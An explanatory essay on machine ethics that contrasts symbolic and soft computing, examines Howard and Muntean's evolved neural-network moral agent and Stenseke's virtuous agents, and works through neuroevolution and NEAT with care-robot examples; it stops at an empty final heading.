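# Soft and hard computing for ethical machines, and neural networks optimised by evolution

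## What machine ethics is, and what hard and soft computing mean

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines' own decisions morally acceptable. Its researchers disagree about what kind of computation this requires. Some write moral principles as explicit rules and have the machine reason from them. Others would let the machine acquire moral competence through approximate methods, such as neural networks improved by simulated evolution. The philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean have made the clearest case for this second approach. Many researchers would combine the two.

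Suppose a robot caregiver brings an elderly patient her evening tablet and she refuses it. Yale Scientific uses a similar case to explain the work of the ethicist Wendell Wallach. If the robot has little autonomy, its designers can foresee the refusal and program the response. As it gains autonomy and can recognise more of the morally relevant facts, they can no longer foresee every situation, and the robot has to judge for itself. The patient may be lucid and dislike the side effects, or she may be confused and have skipped yesterday's tablet too. The tablet may be a vitamin or a heart drug. The robot can accept the refusal, ask again later or call a nurse, and each option strikes a different balance between her health and her right to decide.

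A robot that sorts its options into right and wrong and acts on the result is an artificial moral agent. The term does not imply that the robot is conscious or responsible for its actions. In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished several senses of "ethical agent". A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent, because its program handles money accurately without containing any concept of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons with them. A full ethical agent also has consciousness and free will, and so far only humans qualify. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *Computational Machine Ethics* that the field is currently most interested in explicit agents.

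### Hard and soft computing

The terms "hard" and "soft" come from engineering. Lotfi Zadeh, the Berkeley computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, used them with control systems, data compression and image processing in mind, not morals. In *Fuzzy logic, neural networks, and soft computing*, Zadeh (1994) defined soft computing by its aims: it uses a tolerance for imprecision and uncertainty to get workable, robust and low-cost solutions. It usually looks for an approximate answer, often to an imprecise question. His example is parking, which people find easy because nobody specifies the car's final position exactly. If the position had to be correct to within a few millimetres and a fraction of a degree, parking would take hours or days of manoeuvring and measurement. Precision takes a great deal of time and effort, so a method should be no more precise than the problem requires.

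Hard computing, the traditional alternative, uses exact models, explicit symbols and rules, and its answers follow strictly from its premises. The form that matters in machine ethics is the symbolic method, which reasons over written statements and rules. For example, a symbolic care robot might have a rule that it must call a nurse whenever a patient refuses a life-sustaining drug. Given the facts that a tablet is such a drug and that the patient has refused it, the robot will always conclude that it must call a nurse.

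It is unclear how far the parking example applies to ethics. A car ten centimetres out of place is still parked, and the time before the robot reminds the patient again can also vary a little and still be acceptable. But when the question is whether the robot may hide the tablet in the patient's food, a roughly right answer may simply be wrong. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about how many moral decisions are like the reminder rather than the hidden tablet.

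Zadeh's list of soft methods changed a little over time. In 1994 he filed genetic algorithms, an early kind of evolutionary search, under probabilistic reasoning. Zadeh (1998), in *Some reflections on soft computing, granular computing and their roles*, gave evolutionary computing a place of its own, which makes four principal members:

- Fuzzy logic reasons with classes that have no sharp boundary, such as "tall" or "late".
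- Neurocomputing builds networks of simple units and sets the strength of their connections from data.
- Evolutionary computing searches for a good solution by systematic random variation.
- Probabilistic computing uses probability theory to draw conclusions and choose actions under uncertainty.

Zadeh thought of the four as complementary, and he expected most future systems to mix them.

A hard rule for when a tablet is "overdue" needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is four hours, a tablet that is 3 hours and 59 minutes late is not overdue at all. A fuzzy class instead gives each delay a degree of membership between 0 and 1. If the degree rises in a straight line from 0 at the time the tablet is due to 1 four hours later, a tablet that is three hours late is overdue to degree 0.75. This degree measures how well the word "overdue" fits the delay. It is not a probability, because the length of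 the delay is known.

Suppose also that the patient is calm to degree 0.6 and agitated to degree 0.4. Under one rule, if the tablet is overdue and the patient is calm, the robot asks again in 10 minutes. Under a second rule, if the tablet is overdue and she is agitated, it waits 60 minutes. When two conditions are joined by "and", fuzzy logic commonly uses the smaller of their degrees, so the first rule applies with strength 0.6 and the second with strength 0.4. Averaging the two waits with those weights gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 minutes.

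Soft computing can use rules, as the robot in this example does throughout. Zadeh also insisted that his methods for handling imprecision are themselves well-defined mathematical theories. Ruspini, of the European Centre for Soft Computing, concedes that the term covers a wide array of technologies and is used in several senses, but argues that the original motive was to cope with models too complex to handle exactly. Some soft models are implicit, meaning that nobody can read off how they work, but he considers this an accident of particular treatments or a passing stage in the models' development. If he is right, opacity is a fault of certain soft methods and is not inherent in soft computing.

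### Neural networks and evolutionary algorithms

A neural network is a function made of simple connected units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. For the care robot, the first units might receive the hours of delay, the danger of a missed dose and the number of refusals that week. Later units combine the outputs of earlier ones, and the last unit gives a number that the designers read as "accept the refusal" or "call a nurse".

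At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the answers. Training usually starts with a set of cases whose verdicts are known. A program runs a case through the network, compares the answer with the verdict, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the network gives the wanted answers on the training cases and, if training succeeds, on new cases that resemble them. No one has programmed in a rule that danger outweighs delay, and whatever the network has learned about danger is spread across its weights.

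An evolutionary algorithm searches differently. It starts with a population of perhaps a hundred random candidate solutions and scores each one using a rule called the fitness function. It discards the poor candidates, copies the better ones with small random changes, often mixes parts of two good ones, and scores the new generation in the same way. Because it requires only a score, not an explanation of why a candidate did badly, it can improve things even when nobody knows how they should be changed. The fitness function plays the role that the environment plays in nature, but a person writes it, and the search will favour whatever scores well, whether or not that person intended it.

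The candidates can themselves be neural networks, a combination called neuroevolution. The algorithm then varies the networks' weights, their pattern of connections, or both, as the 2002 algorithm NEAT does. In 1998, Zadeh listed "neuro-genetic" systems among the mixtures he saw appearing.

### Where the ethics comes from, and how the machine computes

Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial morality*, distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to machine ethics, a division that writers easily confuse with the one between hard and soft computing. A top-down builder picks a moral theory or a set of principles and turns it into a procedure. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes the hope behind this approach, which is that an agent that followed the procedure exactly would surely seem ethical to human observers. A bottom-up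 builder lets the machine acquire moral behaviour from examples or trial and error, somewhat as a small child learns what is acceptable before knowing any theory. For example, a top-down care robot starts with a principle of respect for patient autonomy, while a bottom-up one starts with a few thousand patient refusals and how good nurses responded to them.

In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) also classify implementations by technique. "Symbolic" machine ethics uses logic and rules, while "soft" machine ethics uses statistical methods, machine learning and probabilistic reasoning. They remark that bottom-up work naturally suits soft methods and that top-down work is perhaps best served by symbolic ones. This is a tendency with important exceptions. For instance, they cite as an example of machine learning a 2014 program by Michael Anderson and Susan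 Leigh Anderson that learns from cases but produces an explicit ethical rule.

Reinforcement learning, a soft technique, is also an exception, because it can serve both top-down and bottom-up designs. An agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns which behaviour brings the most reward. Where there are too many situations to list in a table, a neural network estimates how good each action is. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that researchers who want ethical behaviour from such an agent mostly modify its reward. In one team's "public civility game", the agent finds rubbish in its path and must learn to take it to a bin rather than throw it at the other agents. The design is top-down when designers write the moral standard into the reward, because the agent then learns only the behaviour. In inverse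 reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward from an expert's demonstrations, so it learns the standard as well and the design is bottom-up.

Ethical machines differ in where their moral standard comes from and in the kind of computation they use to apply it. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) records the approach and technology of every machine it surveys, and the machines cover all four combinations of top-down or bottom-up approach with hard or soft computing. Louise Dennis and colleagues (2016) gave an agent a ranking of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", which it uses to pick the least unethical action. Cloos (2005) designed a utilitarian robot, one that aims at the greatest overall well-being, using Bayes' rule for updating probabilities and Markov models of how situations change. Bertram Malle and colleagues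 (2017) took a bottom-up approach to social norms but used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Howard and Muntean (2017) combined a neural network with an evolutionary algorithm.

| | Symbolic method | Soft method |
|---|---|---|
| **Designers fix the moral standard (top-down)** | Dennis and colleagues: ranked principles, least unethical action | Cloos: utilitarianism with probabilistic models |
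| **The machine acquires the standard (bottom-up)** | Malle and colleagues: social norms in deontic logic | Howard and Muntean: neural network and evolutionary algorithm |

Of these four, Tolmeijer and colleagues record an evaluation only for the Dennis system. A model checker, a program that checks all of a system's possible runs, tested it against its specification. The other three entries show that a combination is conceivable, but give little evidence of how well it works.

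The two axes also clarify the word "hybrid", which authors use differently. Charisi and colleagues report that Wallach and Allen use it for an agent that starts with rules or values and modifies them. In Charisi and colleagues' own classification, a hybrid combines symbolic and soft techniques. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses the word for a machine that learns some of what a theory requires, such as how good or bad various outcomes are, and then applies the theory top-down. A care robot could be a hybrid in any one of these senses but not the others.

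### How many machines of each kind

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases and found 48 ethical machines in 49 papers. Most were top-down, a little under a quarter were hybrid, and about 10 per cent relied on learning alone. Logical reasoning was the most common technology, and Howard and Muntean's design was the only one to combine a neural network with evolutionary computing. Only two machines were based purely on particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Tolmeijer and colleagues' explanation is that general rules are easier to encode than an ability to handle new cases. Their survey also underrepresents evolutionary work because it excluded simulations in which ethics emerges among artificial agents, including evolutionary simulations without validation.

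Zhong and colleagues' newer table of decision methods has 32 top-down entries, 12 bottom-up and 8 hybrid. Half of the bottom-up entries use reinforcement learning. The two surveys do not establish a trend, because Zhong and colleagues aimed for a representative selection rather than a complete one, and because researchers do not apply the categories consistently. Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren wrote programs that compare a new ethical problem with earlier cases, which Tolmeijer and colleagues classify as top-down and Zhong and colleagues as bottom-up. The newer table also lists one 2009 system twice, as top-down and as hybrid.

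A count of systems also doesn't show how large each one is. Delphi, a language model that predicts moral verdicts, takes up one line in the newer table but was trained on far more data than any hand-built rule system uses. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) puts its training data at 1.7 million human annotations.

The counts also don't show which approach works better. Over half of the work that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had no evaluation or only an informal one, and the field had no benchmarks. Four years later, Vishwanath and colleagues found similar problems in reinforcement learning. Teams seldom shared a test setting, and they generally compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethics rather than with a rival design.

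## The case for soft computing in ethical machines

Don Howard and Ioan Muntean developed their ethical machine in three papers between 2014 and 2017. *Artificial moral agents* (Muntean and Howard, 2014) argued that the more autonomy an artificial agent gains, the more it needs moral standards. It took from virtue ethics the idea that each agent builds its own character over time, and proposed using genetic algorithms to build it. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (Muntean and Howard, 2016) described the machine's task more narrowly. The machine learns from data about typical human behaviour to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral, then predicts behaviour consistent with that data in new situations. *Artificial Moral Cognition* (Howard and Muntean, 2017), a book chapter, gave a longer account.

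The chapter's premise is that a moral agent should learn patterns from data instead of following rules. A nurse who has seen patients refuse tablets hundreds of times may know when to keep persuading and when to stop, yet be unable to state a rule that covers every case. A robot that learned from her decisions would not need such a rule to respond to a refusal.

### Four hypotheses

Howard and Muntean build their case on four hypotheses:

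- Computation can simulate, implement or extend moral decision-making.
- An agent's dispositions matter more than its single actions.
- Cases come before principles.
- Soft computation suits an artificial moral agent better than hard computation.

The hypothesis makes a modest claim about computation, because a program can satisfy it by either simulating or extending human judgement. A program could simulate a nurse's decisions without deciding in the way she does, just as a weather model simulates a storm without producing wind. Or it could only extend her judgement, for example by pointing out something she had overlooked.

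The claim about dispositions is more contentious. Howard and Muntean call the mainstream models, including those of Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson and of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, "action-centric". An action-centric program checks in turn whether each option is permissible. Howard and Muntean care more about how the machine tends to behave across many situations. On their view, a robot that nearly always respects a lucid patient's refusal but once calls a nurse needlessly has made a mistake but does not have a bad character.

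The claim about cases is a form of particularism. The machine starts from moral cases, each pairing a described situation and action with a verdict, and learns any general pattern from them. Marcello Guarini had already trained networks to classify killings in this way, and Howard and Muntean took up his approach.

### Moral functionalism

Whether a machine can have any moral competence depends partly on what moral properties are. Howard and Muntean start from moral functionalism, which defines a moral property by the role it fills. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended this theory in 1995. A banknote is money because of what people can do with it, whatever its material. Similarly, an act is unfair because of its place in a web of connections: certain facts make an act unfair, its unfairness counts against doing it, and people tend to resent it.

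Jackson and Pettit hold that if two acts are alike in every descriptive respect, and so are the worlds around them, then the acts are also alike in every moral respect. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. If d(x) is the complete description of an act x and its surroundings, and m(x) is its moral verdict, then m(x) = m(y) whenever d(x) = d(y). This makes the verdict a function of the description. So m(x) = M(d(x)) for some function M, and a machine that computed M would always give the right verdict.

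This gives the hypothesis about computation only limited support. M takes complete descriptions as input, but a robot has only a few measurements. Two refusals may look identical in the robot's records even though one patient is lucid and the other is confused. If the right responses differ, no function of those records can get both right. M may also be so irregular that no manageable number of cases would be enough to learn it.

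Functionalism doesn't favour soft computing over hard either. Howard and Muntean acknowledge that it is compatible with ethical theories based on rules, utility or rights. They say that if the connection between input and output is strict and has no exceptions, the result is a "rule functionalism", which a symbolic program could carry out.

Howard and Muntean call their view "moral dispositional functionalism". As Stenseke (2021) explains in *Artificial virtuous agents*, it treats virtues as dispositional traits that the agent develops by actively learning moral patterns in data. The machine has to fill the right role, but it doesn't have to feel anything. It doesn't need to read minds either, because it works from data about how people behave. Howard and Muntean require it to justify its actions by reconstructing its decisions, although they allow the justification to be a rationalisation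 after the event.

### Virtue ethics for machines

The hypothesis about dispositions comes from virtue ethics, which starts with character and treats traits such as courage and fairness as dispositions to act well. Other theories usually start by asking which action is right. In Stenseke's example, a courageous agent risks itself to save another without consulting a rule or working out the best outcome, simply because that is what a courageous agent does.

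Aristotle thought that a good person also needs *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which the young lack because it comes from experience of particular situations. The philosopher Julia Annas compares becoming virtuous to learning a practical skill such as playing the piano, and Howard and Muntean adopt her comparison. The comparison supports both the hypothesis about cases and the one about dispositions, because a pianist improves by playing particular pieces, and what she gains is an ability to play that extends to pieces she has never seen before.

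Neural networks seem to suit this view because they too can learn context-sensitive distinctions from examples without general rules. Stenseke counts this among the attractions of virtue ethics for machine builders. He also likes that virtue ethics ties good character to an agent's function. A self-driving car with faulty brakes cannot avoid certain collisions, however well its control system chooses. A companion robot for elderly people faces different problems and needs different traits, so Stenseke opposes installing the same general-purpose moral module in both.

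Many machine ethicists have avoided virtue ethics because it seems impossible to codify. Their simplest argument is that machines follow rules and virtuous people do not, so no machine can compute virtue. Stenseke replies that a system whose parts follow rules need not follow rules itself, at least not in the same sense. A neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold, yet a brain made of about 86 billion neurons can act with subtlety. The same may be true of a large artificial network and its units. This reply defeats the argument, but it applies equally to a network that filters spam, so it does not help distinguish a virtuous network from any other.

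The four hypotheses therefore support one another, but none proves the next. If competence lies in dispositions, and an agent acquires dispositions from cases, then training a neural network is attractive because it turns cases directly into dispositions. But hard computing can serve the same ends. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes how Naveen Govindarajulu and colleagues formalised learning from virtuous role models in a logic. Bruce McLaren's case-comparing programs also work on symbolic descriptions. So someone can accept the hypotheses about dispositions and cases but reject the one about soft computing. Finding out whether soft methods work better requires building the machines.

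### The lifeboat model

For their example, Howard and Muntean adapted a metaphor from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1974 compared rich nations to lifeboats surrounded by swimmers. Their version concerns an actual boat and what its driver does. The machine has to learn a function with four kinds of input:

M(facts, action, physical consequences, intentions) = verdict

The facts include the number of seats, the people aboard and the people in the water. The action is coded as +m if the driver takes m people aboard, 0 if he leaves things as they are, and −n if he throws n people out. The physical consequences are what then happens to everyone, and the intentions are what the driver was trying to achieve. The verdict is right, wrong or neutral.

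The learning is supervised, meaning each training case is labelled with a verdict. Howard and Muntean considered deep learning and reinforcement learning equally promising but did not explore them in this model.

Suppose a boat has four seats, with two people aboard and three in the water. The driver may want to rescue people, or he may want a bribe and take only those who pay. The verdicts below are invented for this example, not taken from Howard and Muntean's data.

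| What the driver does | Code | He aims to rescue | He wants a bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes two people aboard | +2 | right | wrong |
| Throws one person out | −1 | wrong | wrong |
| Takes four people aboard | +4 | neutral | neutral |
| Throws three people out | −3 | neutral | neutral |

In the top row, the boat ends up full, two people who might have drowned survive, and one stays in the water, whatever the driver intends. The two cases differ only in the entry for his intention, so a network that has learned both must give that entry enough weight to reverse the verdict.

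A strict consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, would reject the label "wrong" here and say that the driver did the right thing for a bad reason. On that view, both cases should be labelled "right". Muntean and Howard describe their model as minimal in its ethical assumptions, and the learning procedure does assume very little. But the labels can reflect any amount of moral theory, and whoever writes them sides with or against the consequentialist before training starts.

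The bottom two rows describe impossible cases, since only three people are in the water and only two are in the boat. Howard and Muntean label such cases neutral because, they argue, an impossible situation leaves the agent with no options. This conveniently gives every row of the data a verdict, but it makes "neutral" mean two different things. Moving a passenger to an empty seat is a real action that doesn't matter morally, while taking four people from the water when only three are there is not an action at all. A network that gives both the same label hasn't distinguished the permissible from the impossible.

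The impossible cases also affect what kind of network is suitable. A single-layer network connects its inputs directly to its output, so if only the action code increases, the output can only rise or only fall. If wrong is scored as −1, neutral as 0 and right as 1, then for a driver who aims to rescue, the codes −3, −1, +2 and +4 need the scores 0, −1, 1 and 0. The score has to fall, rise and fall again, which a single-layer network cannot achieve from the action code alone. It would need another input, such as a suitable coding of the consequences, or a hidden layer of units between input and output.

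Three short rules would also reproduce the whole table. An impossible action is neutral. A possible action is wrong if the driver wants a bribe or throws someone out. Any other action is right. Howard and Muntean note that a rule-based system can include constraints among its inputs, such as the limit that seating places on the number of people aboard. A lifeboat case with so few features is therefore a weak test of whether soft computing is better than hard. It can show that a network can learn moral verdicts, but the advantage they claim for learning should appear where the relevant features are too many or too subtle for anyone to write the rules.

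The model also leaves out much of the difficulty of moral judgement. In a real rescue, someone would have to notice that the driver was waiting for money. In the lifeboat data, a flag marks bribery, along with other motives such as wanting to save one particular person. Whoever fills in the flag has already interpreted the driver's behaviour. Howard and Muntean say explicitly that his intentions are just data, with no special status inside the machine.

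### Case 14

When Howard and Muntean trained networks on the lifeboat data, the best ones all gave an answer for case 14 that differed from its label. The researchers then looked at the case again and changed the label to "wrong", which matched the networks' answer.

They could defend this by saying that the networks had found an inconsistency. People's moral judgements often conflict, and someone who labels a long list of cases may treat two similar ones differently without noticing. Frank Jackson distinguishes naive folk morality from the mature version that remains once people have removed its inconsistencies and counterintuitive parts. A network that picks out an inconsistent verdict could help them do this. This would extend human moral judgement, which the hypothesis about computation allows.

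The best networks all made the same error, so it must have had a shared cause. If ten networks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting a case wrong, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.1 to the power of 10, or one in ten billion. A mislabelled case is only one possible cause. Case 14 may have been a genuine exception, with too few similar cases in the data for any network to learn it. Or its verdict may have depended on something missing from the inputs, such as whether the patient in the care robot's records was lucid. Networks that learn from the same cases with the same inputs will share these limitations, so agreement among ten of them does not amount to ten independent pieces of evidence that the case was mislabelled.

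The hypothesis about cases makes the relabelling harder to defend. If cases come before principles, we may learn something new from a case that breaks the pattern. Anyone who treats such a case as a mistake just because it breaks the pattern puts the pattern before the case, much as a believer in general principles would put the principle first. Howard and Muntean can answer that they changed the label because, on reflection, they judged the act to be wrong. But then their own judgment justified the change, and the networks only helped them find the case to reconsider.

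Two tests could separate these explanations. The first is to ask people who have not seen the networks' answers to judge case 14 and a few similar cases. If they also say "wrong", the original label was probably a slip. The second is to reverse a handful of labels that nobody disputes and train the networks again. If the best networks disagree with the reversed labels and with few others, their disagreement is a useful sign of a mistake. If they also disagree with many correct labels on unusual cases, their disagreement is mainly a sign that a case is unusual.

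Until someone does this, the episode supports using the networks for proofreading more than it supports using them as moral judges. Once the label on case 14 had changed, a network that classified the case as "wrong" was correct under the new label, so any improvement in its score on that case came from the edit and is not evidence of better moral judgement.

### Robo-virtue and the evolutionary stage

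In Howard and Muntean's design, as Stenseke summarises it, an evolutionary algorithm alters the learning functions of trained neural networks as well as their weights and connections. The designer can add further conditions, such as simplicity, speed or a limit on the number of hidden layers. Howard and Muntean also mention that a neural network could supply the starting population for an evolutionary algorithm, or that both could work on a problem at the same time.

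What they call "robo-virtue" is a pattern of agreement among the networks in a population. Suppose that, after many generations, nearly all of a hundred networks judge it wrong to sell seats in the lifeboat. Their weights may have little in common, and one may have twice as many connections as another, but they share a tendency to respond to bribery in the same way, and this tendency is the virtue. Defining virtue by agreement fits the hypothesis about dispositions well, since the definition does not depend on how any particular network reaches its verdict. The designer can also measure how many networks agree and over how wide a range of cases.

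Agreement is a poor substitute for correctness, though. All the networks descend from the same early population and were judged by the same labels. If those labels were biased against, say, elderly passengers, the surviving networks would probably share the bias, and by this measure their agreement would still count as a virtue. In case 14, the networks agreed with one another against the human label, and their verdict was accepted over it. Always resolving such conflicts in the networks' favour would let the population set its own standard, while never doing so would make its agreement useless, because the labels would already settle every case. The designer therefore needs a further rule for when agreement should count against a human label.

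The lifeboat findings concern what trained networks learned, and there is much less evidence for the evolutionary stage. In the chapter's abstract, Howard and Muntean promise only a brief assessment of the extension to NEAT. Stenseke describes the results as fragmentary and says they come from an experiment in which neural networks learn to identify anomalies in moral data. He adds that crucial implementation details are missing. Howard and Muntean do offer their code and data on request, so other researchers could in principle rerun the experiment.

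Stenseke also doubts that the full plan could work. He says neuroevolution has produced promising results in well-defined environments, but a search over weights, learning functions and structures together has no limit on its number of dimensions. A network can always gain another unit, and each new connection adds another weight to set. He also argues that the definition of fitness is ambiguous and the search highly random, so even infinite computing power would not guarantee a morally excellent agent. The fitness problem is more serious, because a faster computer cannot fix a score that fails to separate good agents from bad ones.

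### Stenseke's virtuous agents

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, shares Howard and Muntean's aim of using neural networks to make machines virtuous. He thinks classifying cases is not enough and wanted agents that act, since a network may label every lifeboat case correctly without doing anything to steer a boat.

Stenseke first had to decide where an artificial agent's virtues should come from. A designer could give it a list of virtues, but the traditional lists differ, and Stenseke thinks an agent can learn what general terms such as "fairness" require only by dealing with particular situations. The agent could instead imitate virtuous people, so that the designer need not define virtue. But people disagree about who is virtuous, and the agent will be no better than the people it copies.

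Stenseke's alternative is to use *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing or living well, as the machine's reward. If the designer defines eudaimonia as increasing some moral good X, the virtues are whatever traits help the agent increase X. For example, if X is how well patients fare over a month, a care robot might find that badgering them about vitamins makes them refuse their heart drugs as well. It would then learn patience without being given a rule about it. The designer chooses the good to pursue, which is top-down, and the agent learns from experience how to pursue it, which is bottom-up.

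Stenseke put the idea into practice in 2022, in what he presents as the first technical implementation of artificial virtuous agents in moral simulations. The agents live in a virtual environment called BridgeWorld, a version of the tragedy of the commons, where each individual gains by putting itself first but everyone does badly if all of them do so. The agents have to balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper.

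Each virtue in the design is a disposition, implemented as a neural network that takes input from the environment and determines what the agent does. The agent then checks whether the action raised or lowered its eudaimonia, and a learning system that stands in for practical wisdom adjusts the disposition accordingly. The agents learn from the results of their actions without a role model, unlike the lifeboat networks, which learned from verdicts that people had already written.

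Stenseke reports that the agents learned to tackle the cooperation problems and that they showed the core features of virtue ethics: moral character, dispositional virtues, learning from experience and the pursuit of eudaimonia. The cooperation result is more informative because the agents could have failed to learn to cooperate, whereas several of the other features are built into the design. An agent whose networks represent virtues and whose reward represents eudaimonia will have dispositions and pursue eudaimonia in the technical sense, however it behaves. Whether its dispositions count as virtues depends on how closely they resemble the human traits, for instance whether an agent that is generous in BridgeWorld would still be generous in an environment where generosity was never rewarded.

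One can also question whether the theory behind the agents is still virtue ethics. Stenseke criticises Govindarajulu and colleagues for defining admiration by the good or bad results of an action, which he thinks makes their model fundamentally consequentialist. His own agents keep a disposition when it increases a good that the designer has chosen, so the same criticism could apply to them. He can reply that Aristotle also defined virtues by their contribution to a good life, and that his agents develop lasting traits instead of calculating the outcome of each action. This reply is reasonable, but the designer still chooses the good, and the networks learn whatever traits serve it.

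## How evolution optimises a neural network

Howard and Muntean wanted to use an evolutionary algorithm to improve a population of neural networks, but published little about how that stage worked. The method is standard, and in its simplest form the designer fixes the network's structure and evolution finds only the weights. *Neuroevolution Tutorial* (2024), a course from that year's Artificial Life conference, treats the list of weights as a genome in which each weight is a gene. A program can turn any such list back into a network, run it and score it.

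Each generation has five steps:

1. The program runs every network and scores it with the fitness function.
2. It selects the best networks as parents.
3. It crosses the parents over, so that each child gets some genes from one and some from the other.
4. It mutates the children by changing a few of their genes at random.
5. It puts the children in the place of the weakest networks.

### One generation by hand

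A very small network for the care robot could have two inputs and a single unit. The input for danger is 1 if the patient has refused a heart drug and 0 if she has refused a vitamin. The input for confusion is 1 if she is confused and 0 if she is lucid. The unit computes

total = (danger weight × danger) + (confusion weight × confusion) + bias

where the bias is a number that it adds whatever the inputs are. If the total is above 0, the robot calls a nurse. Otherwise it accepts the refusal. A genome therefore has three genes: the danger weight, the confusion weight and the bias.

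Four training cases cover every combination of inputs. Under their labels, which are invented for this example, the robot should call a nurse only when a confused patient refuses a heart drug. Fitness is the number of correct verdicts.

| Network | Genome | Lucid, vitamin | Lucid, heart drug | Confused, vitamin | Confused, heart drug | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5, −0.3) | accept | call (wrong) | accept | call | 3 |
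| B | (−0.5, 1, −0.3) | accept | accept | call (wrong) | call | 3 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | call (wrong) | call (wrong) | call (wrong) | call | 1 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.4, 0.2) | call (wrong) | accept | call (wrong) | accept (wrong) | 1 |

For example, when a lucid patient refuses a heart drug, network A's total is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the robot calls a nurse when it should not.

A and B become the parents. The program cuts both genomes after the first gene and swaps the pieces. Child E gets A's danger weight and the rest of B, which gives (1, 1, −0.3). Child F gets B's danger weight and the rest of A, which gives (−0.5, −0.5, −0.3).

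Crossover has made E worse than either parent. E calls a nurse whenever danger or confusion is present, so it gets only two cases right. Mutation then happens to add −0.9 to E's bias. E's genome is now (1, 1, −1.2), so its total is above 0 only when danger and confusion are both present, and it gets all four cases right. Mutation also adds 0.4 to F's danger weight, after which F gets three cases right. E and F replace C and D, and the average fitness rises from 2 to 3.25.

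The program corrected E's bias by chance, without any step that diagnosed the mistake. A different random number might have left the mistake in place, and then only later generations could have corrected it.

The scores also don't reflect how morally serious each mistake is. A and F both score 3, but A calls a nurse needlessly, while F never calls one, even for a confused patient who has refused her heart drug. If the designer thinks F's mistake is worse, they have to give that case more weight in the fitness function.

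*Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (Nunley, 2026) used the same loop on a larger problem. Pairs of simulated agents had to reach safe cover before a predator struck, and only one agent in each pair received a warning of which cover was safe. Each genome had 83 genes. In each of 150 generations, five parents from a population of 30 produced the offspring, mutation changed 5 per cent of each child's genes, and the best network passed to the next generation unchanged.

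Nunley tested each genome in 20 trials and computed its fitness as 0.9 times its worst result plus 0.1 times its average. A genome that scored 1 in 19 trials and 0.4 in the other would have an average of 0.97 but a fitness of 0.46. A designer who cares most about preventing rare disasters could score a care robot the same way.

Luck made a large difference to the outcome. Only about 5 per cent of more than 2,000 separate runs produced agents that survived every trial. At that rate, someone who ran the algorithm 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one such agent. So a report of one successful moral agent would mean little unless it included the number of failed runs.

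### How NEAT evolves the structure

If a network's structure is fixed in advance, the designer has to guess how many hidden units it needs. This was a problem in the lifeboat model, where a network without a hidden layer could not always fit the labels. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen designed NEAT in 2002 so that evolution could find the structure along with the weights.

NEAT usually starts with networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. Each gene describes one connection, giving the two units it joins, its weight, and whether it is switched on. A mutation can change a weight, add a connection between two existing units, or insert a new unit into an existing connection. To insert a unit, NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones. The one leading into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the one leading out keeps the old weight, so that the network's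 behaviour changes little at first.

Crossover is difficult when genomes differ in length. It can also go wrong when two networks do the same thing but list their hidden units in a different order. Suppose the first parent lists a unit for danger and then a unit for confusion, and the second parent lists them in reverse. A child that takes its first unit from the first parent and its second unit from the second parent may get two danger units and no way to detect confusion.

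NEAT solves this by giving each new connection a number, called a historical marking, which descendants inherit. For example, a care robot's first networks might have connections 1, 2 and 3, leading from danger, confusion and the number of refusals to the output. Then network G gains a unit on the danger connection, which adds connections 4 and 5. Network H gains a unit on the confusion connection, which adds 6 and 7, and later links danger to that unit with connection 8. When G and H have a child, NEAT lines up their genes by number. The child takes each of the shared connections 1 to 3 from either parent at random, and takes the unshared ones from the fitter parent.

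The numbers also let NEAT measure how different two networks are. The compatibility distance is

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

Here E is the number of excess genes, which have higher numbers than any gene in the other genome. D is the number of disjoint genes, the other genes that only one parent has. W is the average difference between the weights of the shared genes, N is the number of genes in the larger genome, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each term counts.

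For G and H, connections 6, 7 and 8 are excess and connections 4 and 5 are disjoint, so E = 3 and D = 2. If the weights of their shared connections differ by 0.5 on average, then W = 0.5. Stanley and Miikkulainen typically used c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4, and they allowed N = 1 for genomes with fewer than 20 genes. The distance is then 3 + 2 + 0.2 = 5.2, which exceeds their usual threshold of 3, so G and H belong to different species.

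Species protect new structures, because a new hidden unit often lowers a network's score until evolution has adjusted the weights around it. If the network had to compete against all the others, it could die out before then. NEAT therefore divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. If ten networks of an old species score 3 each and two of a new species score 2 each, the adjusted scores add up to 3 for the old species and 2 for the new one. The new species then gets about five out of 12 children, compared with between one and two if NEAT allotted them by raw score.

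Finally, the method grows networks from a minimal structure. *Neuroevolution Tutorial* explains that this avoids searching through more weights than necessary and makes it feasible to find large networks when the task requires them. In the lifeboat model, for example, NEAT could begin without a hidden layer and add units until the networks fitted the labels.

### Evolution strategies

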